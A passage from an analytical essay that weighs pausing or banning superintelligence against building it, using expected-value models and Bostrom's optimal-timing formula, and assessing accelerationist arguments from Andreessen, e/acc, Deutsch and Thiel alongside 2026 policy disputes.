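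The argument from reversibility, which supports waiting because people can still build later but can't undo building, has two weaknesses. First, people can reverse a decision not to build only while they have the knowledge, institutions and political freedom to do so, and a ban might erode all three. Second, the argument applies equally every year, so someone who always follows it will never build superintelligence, even though each delay looked sensible. Supporters of waiting need to know how low the remaining risk must be before they stop waiting, and how likely it is that they will be unable to build by then.

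### Weighing a pause that might never end

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. It is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature. Let

- p<sub>0</sub> be the chance of catastrophe if we build superintelligence now,
- p<sub>1</sub> be the chance of catastrophe if we build it after a pause,
- q be the chance that the pause becomes permanent, and
- f be the share of value lost if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

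A future in which superintelligence arrives safely has a value of 1, and catastrophe has a value of 0. The term f includes background risk, which is the continuing chance of catastrophe from other causes in a world without superintelligence. The inequality omits the value lost through delay because that loss is very small on an impersonal view.

Building now has an expected value of 1 − p<sub>0</sub>. With a pause, there is a chance of 1 − q that we build later, which is worth 1 − p<sub>1</sub>, and a chance of q that we never build, which is worth 1 − f. The expected value of the pause is therefore

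(1 − q)(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + q(1 − f) = 1 − p<sub>1</sub> − q(f − p<sub>1</sub>)

and the pause is better than building now when

**p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > q × (f − p<sub>1</sub>)**

The left side is the risk that the pause removes. The right side is the chance that the pause never ends, multiplied by how much worse never building is than building after the pause.

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk, a pause would halve it to 10%, and never building would lose 90% of the value. The pause lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, but if it became permanent, the expected loss would be 80 points higher than from building at the end of the pause. The pause is therefore worth it if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 10/80, or 12.5%. If never building would lose 10% of the value or less, the pause is worth it however likely it is to become permanent,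 because never building is then no worse than building at the end of the pause.

If a ban is certain to be permanent, q is 1 and the inequality reduces to p<sub>0</sub> > f. Such a ban is better than building now only if the chance of catastrophe is greater than the share of value the ban gives up.

| p<sub>0</sub> | p<sub>1</sub> | f | The pause is better if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% | below 12.5% |
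| 20% | 10% | almost 100% | below about 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | below 25% |
| 20% | 18% | 90% | below about 2.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 90% | below about 5.9% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | anything |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | anything |

Raising f from 90% to almost 100% hardly changes the answer. Once most of the future's value depends on superintelligence, it matters little to this choice whether the missing lives number 10<sup>32</sup> or 10<sup>52</sup>. How much the pause improves safety matters much more.

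People who think, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that building superintelligence now would almost certainly be fatal can support a pause without worrying much about q. If p<sub>0</sub> is 95% and f is 90%, even a permanent ban is better than building now. If value simply adds up and f is almost 100%, a permanent ban is worse than building now, because a 5% chance of the whole cosmos is better than a certain billion years on Earth. But even then, a pause that cut the risk to 50% would be better than building now as long as q stayed below about 90%.

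Ord's estimates are much lower. In *The Precipice* he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, and *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) says that none of his estimates had moved very far. His figure isn't quite p<sub>0</sub>, because it covers a century in which researchers may make AI safer. If p<sub>0</sub> were 10% and a pause halved it, the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were less than about 6%. People who think superintelligence is already fairly safe should therefore be choosier about pauses, since there is less danger to remove.

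Assigning catastrophe zero value is an assumption too. Some people would be content for machines to replace us, and if a world run by such machines kept part of the value, p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub> should be smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would keep any. They say that a superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds.

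Under maxipok, f is 100% if a permanent ban counts as an existential catastrophe and 0% if it doesn't, so maxipok can't account for a ban that loses half the value of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, makes a similar but more general criticism: concentrating only on existential risk would be justified if likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless.

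The terms also depend on one another. A longer and stricter pause gives researchers more time, which should lower p<sub>1</sub>, but it may also raise q. Harm from enforcing a permanent ban would add to f, as would anything else that made a world without superintelligence more dangerous.

### Whether speed is worth anything in itself

Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that even if progress makes life better, getting everything sooner may not be a gain at all. He imagines moving all progress forward by one year, so that science, the economy, institutions and moral norms are each a year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends human history.

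If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, such as when the Sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with one at the final, presumably much higher, quality. But progress itself may cause the end, as in Ord's example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after its discovery. Advancing progress by a year then also brings extinction forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

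Superintelligence could be such a technology. If building it would be as risky in 2030 as in 2060, building it in 2030 wouldn't make anyone safer, and if it killed everyone, it would do so thirty years earlier.

In a footnote, Ord suggests a promising way to defend the case for speed. If the final years of history will be ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is good in expectation as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed, because a 10% chance of gaining a year worth ten offsets the certain loss of a year worth one. Life after superintelligence might be thousands of times as good as life now, in which case a very small chance would be enough. So speed probably has some value. But this doesn't help to justify haste at the expense of safety, because better final years make survival more valuable by the same factor, and one extra year is still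 only a billionth of a billion-year future.

Ord stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad, and he leaves open the possibility that it is better than stasis. His argument therefore counts against hurrying but doesn't support relinquishment. He finds it more promising to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, perhaps by improving institutions and moral understanding while delaying science and technology. Pausing AI while safety research continues would be a narrow version of this approach.

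### How much safety a pause would buy

Even a delay with few downsides achieves nothing if superintelligence is just as dangerous afterwards. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why an early pause might hardly lower the risk. Until AI with the necessary abilities exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. He expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have such a system, when they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his model, very rapid progress lasts a few weeks or months, followed by about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and then slow work on fundamentals.

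If Bostrom is right, a year's pause just before deployment is worth much more than a year's pause now. A badly timed pause could even make p<sub>1</sub> higher than p<sub>0</sub>. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while development stood still, and AI could then leap ahead when the pause ended. The work might move to less careful developers. People might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse another one when it would help. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AI with these abilities and then being ready to slow down.

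Bostrom's models recommend pauses of months or a few years in many cases, partly because they count only people alive today, who lose a lot with each year of waiting. Häggström finds this infuriating in someone whose earlier work did so much to make people care about future generations. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for first studying what is best for people alive today and postponing the impersonal question to a time that may never come. On an impersonal view, which also counts future people, it would be worth waiting through the slow years of fundamental research too. Still, Bostrom's point about when researchers learn the most doesn't depend on whose interests count.

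Yudkowsky and Soares think the period Bostrom hopes to use for learning is the one in which a mistake could kill everyone. They argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solutions were safe. They want to stop early and spend the time producing better researchers, because they think exceptional people can sometimes get things right in advance, as Einstein did when he worked out general relativity long before satellite clocks could confirm it. Amodei is closer to Bostrom, since he thinks people can learn a lot from current models. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can learn to control a superintelligence by experimenting on systems that fall just short of one.

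Supporters of a pause may only need to show that it would make superintelligence slightly safer. If the pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and p<sub>0</sub> and f are 20% and 90% as before, it only has to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, a reduction of two percentage points is far too little.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how long to wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every ten years. Waiting another year makes sense as long as the reduction in risk protects more value than the delay loses. (Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that similarly balances safety progress against background risk.) If the only losses are the time itself and the galaxies that recede out of reach, the best time to build is about 235 years from now. But if each year of the pause also carries a one in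 a thousand chance of making it permanent, with f still at 90%, the best wait drops to about forty years. If that chance is one in a hundred, the best wait is about eight years, and the risk is still around 11% when it ends. Anyone who finds 11% unacceptable has a strong reason to design a ban that people can lift.

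## The accelerationist view that caution about AI is the greater danger

Accelerationists oppose any ban on superintelligence, even a reversible one. They think that slowing AI down is more dangerous than building it, for three main reasons: people will die of things that AI could have prevented, a civilisation that stops growing will decay, and fear of catastrophe will produce a world government that ends science. Accelerationists often use more than one of these arguments, but each has to be judged separately. The investor Peter Thiel, who makes the argument about world government, accepts that AI is dangerous.

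### Deaths that AI could have prevented

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) contains the best-known statement of the argument from lost lives. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI would have prevented had it been allowed to exist "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

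Failing to invent a cure isn't normally killing, but Andreessen is accusing people who stop others from inventing things, which is a more serious charge. Someone who slashes an ambulance's tyres is responsible for the patient's death in a way that someone who never trained as a paramedic is not. A government that forbids a company to develop a cure looks more like the person who slashed the tyres.

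Even so, "murder" is the wrong word, because murderers normally intend to kill and supporters of a ban are trying to prevent deaths. Whether they are doing something wrong depends on what else the technology would do. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide who finds someone trapped on the only road. Foot thought the driver may not run over that person to save the five. If that is right, a bystander who blocks the road to protect the trapped person isn't murdering the five. If the danger from superintelligence is real, people who hold it back because they think it might kill others are in much the same position as the bystander.

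Drug regulation is a closer comparison. While regulators wait for trial results, patients die whom the drug would have saved. Critics of regulators have long complained that these deaths get too little weight because the victims of a delay are usually harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug. Andreessen is right to insist that such deaths count. But judging whether a trial is worth the wait also requires counting the patients whom untested drugs would kill, and he never weighs the deaths that AI might cause. He mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names for what he calls a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

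Even a very small added risk of extinction can outweigh the lives saved by developing AI faster. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so an AI that ended them one year sooner would save about that many lives. More than eight billion people are alive, so if haste raised the chance of AI killing everyone by one in seven thousand, the expected deaths would roughly cancel the gain. Safer cars and faster vaccine design also probably don't need superintelligence. A narrow ban could still allow them, though a badly drafted one might not.

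Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power. He calls the failure to build far more reactors perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and he blames it on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until someone shows it is safe. Caution probably did kill people here, because countries burned coal instead and the smoke was deadly. Even Yudkowsky and Soares share his enthusiasm for nuclear energy. But the worst reactor accident would leave nearly everyone alive to learn from it, so the case shows only that caution can do more harm than it prevents when people would survive the accidents.

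### Grow or die

Andreessen also believes that societies, like sharks, "grow or die". He says growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so only technology can keep growth going. Without growth, he expects people to fight over what there is until society collapses. If he is right, a comfortable billion years on Earth would require continued technological progress.

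Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") claim that physics supports this view. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the movement's principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The podcast Bankless identifies Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI startup Extropic. Andreessen lists both pseudonyms first among his "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

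Their argument begins with a genuine result about heat and probability, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability of a physical process with the probability of the same process running exactly backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e<sup>ΔS/k</sup>

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces, which for our purposes measures how much energy it spreads out as heat, and k is a tiny constant. Suppose a 100-gram ball falls ten centimetres and comes to rest, warming the floor by about a tenth of a joule. The exponent is then about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which is why a ball at rest never rises back into the air as the floor beneath it cools slightly.

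The physicist Jeremy England used this kind of result to propose an idea he called dissipative adaptation. If an outside source keeps supplying energy to matter, the matter sometimes happens to form arrangements that absorb the energy well and release it as heat. These changes are hard to undo, so the arrangements can build up over time. England thought this might help explain how lifelike behaviour begins.

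Beff Jezos and bayeslord go much further, saying that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into entropy. Life does this by making copies of itself, intelligence does it by finding new sources of energy, and companies, states and markets do it on a larger scale. They argue that intelligence should spread into space because most of the available energy lies beyond the solar system, and that it will have to leave biological bodies behind to get there. They describe the aim of e/acc as following the "will of the universe".

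The theorem doesn't support this. It compares a process with its own reverse, so it can't be used to predict which of two different futures will happen. A growing forest and a forest fire both produce entropy, and the equation doesn't favour either. It also doesn't determine how fast anything should go. Thermodynamics favours the conversion of diamond into graphite at room temperature, but the change would take far longer than the age of the universe. If the goal were to produce entropy, a civilisation should probably put its galaxy into a black hole, since black holes hold most of the known entropy in the universe. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would presumably object that they want civilisation to turn energy into "utility", but what counts as useful depends on somebody's purposes, which physics doesn't determine.

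Even if the universe favoured growth, that wouldn't make growth good. A reader's comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her body to return its nitrogen to the soil. The appeal to nature also doesn't easily explain why anyone should join the movement. If physics guarantees an accelerating civilisation, regulators can't prevent one. But if they can, the outcome depends on human choices, and people need some other reason to choose acceleration. They might say that conscious life is valuable and more of it would be better, but this is Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

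The two accelerationists have a better argument about control. They say regulators work with simple models of a society too complex for anyone to predict. They add that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy, and that a corrupt person at the top can damage everything below. They therefore think it is safer to let many approaches compete, and they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more between its members.

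This is a reasonable case against central planning, but Fisher's theorem is about populations in which the failures die and the others carry on. If a single failure can kill everybody, more variety raises the risk. With a hundred independent AI projects, each with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes it. The worry about hierarchies also applies to superintelligence, because an AI that outcompeted everyone else could become the most powerful central controller in history.

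### Static societies

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch explains more convincingly how stagnation could be fatal. Andreessen quotes him on the duty to be optimistic, not on this argument.

A static society, in Deutsch's sense, is one that changes so slowly that its members don't notice. It stays that way by raising children to follow its customs and by suppressing the critical thinking that might lead them to change those customs. Such a society can last for centuries. But new problems, such as droughts, diseases and invaders, keep arriving, and nobody can predict what knowledge will solve them. A society that creates very little knowledge will eventually meet a problem it can't solve in time. One of Deutsch's examples is Easter Island, where he thinks people kept carving statues while the forests disappeared, though archaeologists now dispute much of that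 story.

Deutsch doesn't think a society can protect itself by avoiding everything it hasn't proved safe, because some of the worst dangers don't come from its own inventions. He thinks its best protection is the ability to learn quickly. This is awkward for supporters of relinquishment, who can list the dangers superintelligence would bring but not all the dangers it might be needed to prevent.

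A society without superintelligence needn't be static, however. Deutsch's static societies suppress criticism of all kinds, whereas a country that bans one technology can still have universities, elections and rival laboratories. Deutsch also believes that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand, with computers to make up for our limited speed and memory. If so, we don't need a superior kind of mind to keep solving problems. His argument about static societies would count against a ban if people were too slow without superintelligence, or if the ban spread to scientific inquiry in general.

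His emphasis on knowledge could even support a pause. Learning how to control a superintelligence also creates knowledge, and researchers can continue that work while nobody builds one, though they may learn more slowly without the strongest systems to experiment on.

### Thiel's fear of world government

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir and, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. He set out his view in two interviews recorded in October 2024, beginning with the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. He is far gloomier than Andreessen. He says that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many worry about AI, are "winning the argument" in Silicon Valley about its dangers. He dismisses talk of a godlike intelligence, but takes autonomous weapons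 and an arms race with China seriously.

Thiel wants to add a totalitarian world government to the list of existential risks, and thinks it is as big a danger as nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI. Like extinction, it would be irreversible. In the second Hoover Institution interview, he says it might come about because people who are frightened enough of a technology will accept whatever promises to stop it. If the technology can cross borders, only a worldwide authority can stop it, and to prevent anyone from programming a dangerous AI, that authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". It would have no rival to restrain it, and its subjects would have nowhere else to go.

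Thiel calls this government the Antichrist, a biblical figure that he says can be understood as a person, a system or a type. Older novels about the Antichrist never properly explained how he takes over the world. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would do it by talking about Armageddon all the time and offering people "peace and safety".

He also thinks that fear has already slowed progress outside computing. He says the world has perhaps a hundred times as many PhDs as it had a century ago, so even if science is advancing at the same rate, the average researcher is 99% less productive. He expects that if growth stopped, people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics would become more autocratic. So although new technologies are dangerous, he believes it is "even more dangerous not to do them".

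The figures on PhDs are weak evidence that fear is to blame for slow progress. They fit equally well with the idea that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, which Thiel himself mentions. He also says he has wondered whether a world with much faster progress would have destroyed itself by now. If slow progress helped humanity survive the Cold War, caution may have been worth the lost progress.

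The claim that banning superintelligence would lead to zero growth also needs more support. *EA as Antichrist*, a sympathetic reconstruction of his reasoning, adds the premise that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future. Even with that premise, it concludes only that we should accept more risk "on the margin". Many proposals, such as the one by Scher and colleagues, would also let people keep using existing AI, which could support growth for some time.

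Thiel says that people should worry about both dangers but be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to pay a danger more attention, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. And some of the people Thiel criticises have not neglected this one. Bostrom co-edited a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that included a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the threat of lasting totalitarianism.

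Thiel's main target is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what humanity could do if it discovered a technology that would, by default, very likely devastate civilisation. The remedies he considers include extremely effective policing, effective global governance and making people's motives less varied. Thiel describes these fairly accurately but treats them as Bostrom's programme. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that the surveillance and global governance he discusses could lead to tyranny. In 2023 he worried about a permanent ban on AI, so the two men have more in common than Thiel suggests.

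If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, though, the technology is no less dangerous just because world government would be terrible. Thiel hopes for a "narrow path" between the two disasters. He suggests that sceptics of globalisation should negotiate international agreements, because they will pay attention to the details, but he doesn't explain how this path would stop a technology that a few people anywhere could use to kill everyone.

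Thiel became harsher in private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to leaked recordings reported by SpaceDaily, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the same passage, also in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said that in earlier centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist. He was describing a type of person, not calling Yudkowsky the Antichrist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel sees such people as unwitting helpers who build institutions that a tyrant could later take over.

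Yudkowsky wants to halt only one technology, and not forever, so the description doesn't fit him. But the worry about unwitting helpers doesn't depend on what he intends. His treaty would need international inspectors, and later governments might use them for other purposes. How serious this danger is depends on what enforcement would involve and whether people could still remove the enforcers. Thiel's examples make the danger hard to judge, because he also described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as signs of an emerging world government. If those count, so does almost any international agreement, and his objection has little to do with AI.

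Thiel lectured on the Antichrist again in Rome in March 2026, and later that year he and Sam Wolfe published the essay *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who they think believed he was living in the end times. They mention AI only once, among the dangers that frighten young people, and don't argue that a world government would stop science. The interviews and lectures are much better sources for that argument.

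Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist suspiciously resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument. Lichtenberg's more serious complaint is that casting people who want to regulate AI as servants of the Antichrist makes it impossible to discuss with them whether a particular rule is any good.

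### When the whole cosmic future is at stake

Some accelerationists care about the cosmic future as much as Bostrom does. Andreessen expects our descendants to live in the stars, and e/acc supporters want intelligence to spread through the universe. They therefore have to answer Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters far more than speed when the future is so long. They have offered three answers, each changing a different part of the inequality in the previous section.

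One answer is that the risk from AI is negligible. In another 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is a machine that people build and control and has no goals of its own. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were only 1% and a pause would halve it. If never building superintelligence would still lose 90% of the value, the pause would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 0.6%. Someone this confident that AI is safe can therefore oppose nearly every pause without contradiction.

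That confidence is hard to justify at the end of 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They could be mistaken, but they know these systems well and have a large financial stake in them.

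Accelerationists also argue that a pause wouldn't make AI any safer. If so, even a small chance of the pause becoming permanent is too much. Andreessen believes that democracies with weak technology lose to their autocratic rivals, so a pause might give the lead to someone worse. This is a good objection to a pause by one country, but it is much weaker against an agreement that its rivals also keep. Beff Jezos and bayeslord say that controlling a system as complicated as civilisation is practically impossible, but the same difficulty would seem to apply to steering civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence.

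The third answer is that it might not be so bad if AI replaced us. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have no special loyalty to biological life, and they say we needn't worry about "zombie" intelligences that feel nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* rejects the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness, and treats the claim about zombies as a central disagreement.

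Nobody knows whether the claim is true. Evolution would favour conscious machines only if consciousness did something useful that an unconscious machine couldn't do as efficiently. Bostrom has argued that competition could instead eliminate consciousness, leaving what he calls "a Disneyland without children", a technologically advanced world with nobody there to enjoy it.

Caution would be worthwhile even if AI successors preserved much of the future's value. In the earlier example, a pause cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and never building superintelligence loses 90% of the value. If a world run by the successors kept none of the value, the pause would be worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 12.5%. The limit would be about 6% if they kept half the value and about 1% if they kept nine-tenths. Making AI safer would gain nothing on an impersonal view only if they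 kept all of it, and even then the people they replaced would probably object.

Thiel doesn't rely on any of these answers. He grants that AI is dangerous but argues that a pause could easily become permanent and that the resulting world would be terrible. Under a totalitarian world government, the share of value lost might be close to 100%, even by the standards of people who don't care about other galaxies. If so, a permanent ban would be better than building now only if building now were almost certain to end in catastrophe. This is a stronger case against relinquishment than anything in Andreessen's manifesto, but it requires that a ban be very likely to lead to such a government, and Thiel argues mainly that it could.

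### Accelerationists and policy in late 2026

The accelerationists have an influential ally in David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September, after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Sacks told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the debate, was "orchestrated".

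But Sacks has not argued that humanity must have superintelligence. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down and could simply "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to the antitrust exemption and government approval process they wanted in return. He thought the exemption would let them form a cartel, and that product liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful.

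Liability works well for faulty cars because victims can sue and the manufacturer can pay. It does much less to discourage companies from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster, since a company can't lose more than it owns and no court would exist to hear the case after an extinction.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, drew a sharper response. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs that sell a single family of models, and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

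The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. An audit may cost a startup nearly as much as it costs Anthropic, so mandatory audits could well protect the biggest companies. The proposed waiting period would mostly hold back whoever had the strongest new model, giving competitors time to catch up. Whether startups would have to comply depends on the threshold the law sets. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) described Sacks's objection to an earlier draft bill, which treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as a frontier system. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold in 2023, and the computing power needed to reach it gets cheaper every year. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so part of the dispute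 is about a threshold that legislators could raise over time.

Critics question Sacks's motives too. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that he has extensive investments in AI and has steered the president's policy to the industry's benefit. Since both Sacks and Amodei have money at stake, their interests are a poor guide to which of them is right.

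So far, policy has stayed close to what Sacks wants. On 29 September, the leading labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, and VandeHei and Allen found still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Accelerationists have much less support among the people who run the labs. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

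## The view that people alive today would lose the most

Someone with a person-affecting view, who cares only about existing people, may have more reason to hurry to build superintelligence than someone who cares about the next billion years. On this view, nobody loses anything when 10<sup>52</sup> possible lives never begin, which seems to favour caution. But everyone now alive is going to die, mostly of ageing and disease, and superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

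Andreessen complained that slowing AI costs lives, but he never weighed those lives against the danger. Bostrom does so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for advanced heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation.

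### Now or never

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30).

He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at 0.05% to 0.08%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who never ages and has a 0.07% chance of dying each year lives for an average of about 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

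If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the break-even risk drops to 33%. A better life raises both figures. If life afterwards were twice as good, they would be about 99% and 67%.

In the third section's inequality, f was the share of value lost if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Here f is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Someone who simply adds up all possible future lives would get a similar figure, so both views imply that relinquishment would be a huge loss, though they differ on who would suffer it.

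Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. Some readers found the number arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If successful superintelligence gave people a million years, the break-even risk would be 99.996%. As the promised lifespan grows, the calculation justifies a risk ever closer to certain death. Bostrom's older estimates of cosmic value have the same problem, but they count lives instead of years.

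### How long to wait

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long it would be worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. His model has four quantities:

- m<sub>0</sub>, the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, is 1/40.
- m<sub>1</sub>, the yearly chance of dying after it arrives safely, is 1/1,400.
- p<sub>0</sub> is the chance of catastrophe if people build it today.
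- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, so after t years it is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>.

A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are the years lived before the launch plus the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by 1,400. The wait that makes this total as large as possible is

**t* = (1/r) ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]**

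If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. The fraction (m<sub>0</sub> + r)/(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) is then about 5.37. If the initial risk is 20%, the term in brackets is 1.07, its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by r gives a best wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the term in brackets is 2.68 and the best wait is 9.4 years.

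In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that level, another year of safety work would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But a person would also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had about an 81% chance of going well, an expected loss of about two points. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk is above 18.6%.

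Bostrom works out the best wait for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | never |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is longest when the risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, people don't need to wait long. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, and people die in the meantime. Never building superintelligence is the best choice only when the risk is above 97% and nobody is making AI any safer, because with any steady progress the risk eventually becomes low enough to go ahead.

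### A death rate that is too high

One simplification makes Bostrom's model greatly overstate the urgency of building superintelligence. He reasonably assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, but he turns this into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate, more than 200 million people would die in the coming year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies about 62 million, or roughly 0.75% of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now, but in the model many of them die soon.

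This makes a large difference to the timing but none to the choice between now and never, which depends only on the averages. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same reasoning implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait somewhat, to around a decade.

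The healthy twenty-year-old is an extreme case. She already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone, so an early launch would not yet increase her life expectancy. A man with ten years to live could gain from one. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, his best wait under Bostrom's formula is only about four months.

Even with realistic death rates, people who count only the living should be much less patient than people who count everyone. About 8% of those now alive will die in the next ten years, and roughly a quarter in the next thirty. Suppose again that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause is still worth it only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 4%, compared with about 11% on an impersonal view. A thirty-year pause wouldn't be worth it even if it eliminated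 the risk, because more people would die waiting than the pause could be expected to save. But if the initial risk were 50%, a thirty-year pause would be worth it as long as it cut the risk to about 33% or less.

### Impatience, risk aversion and the worst off

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. These are the best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
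|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year of life counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
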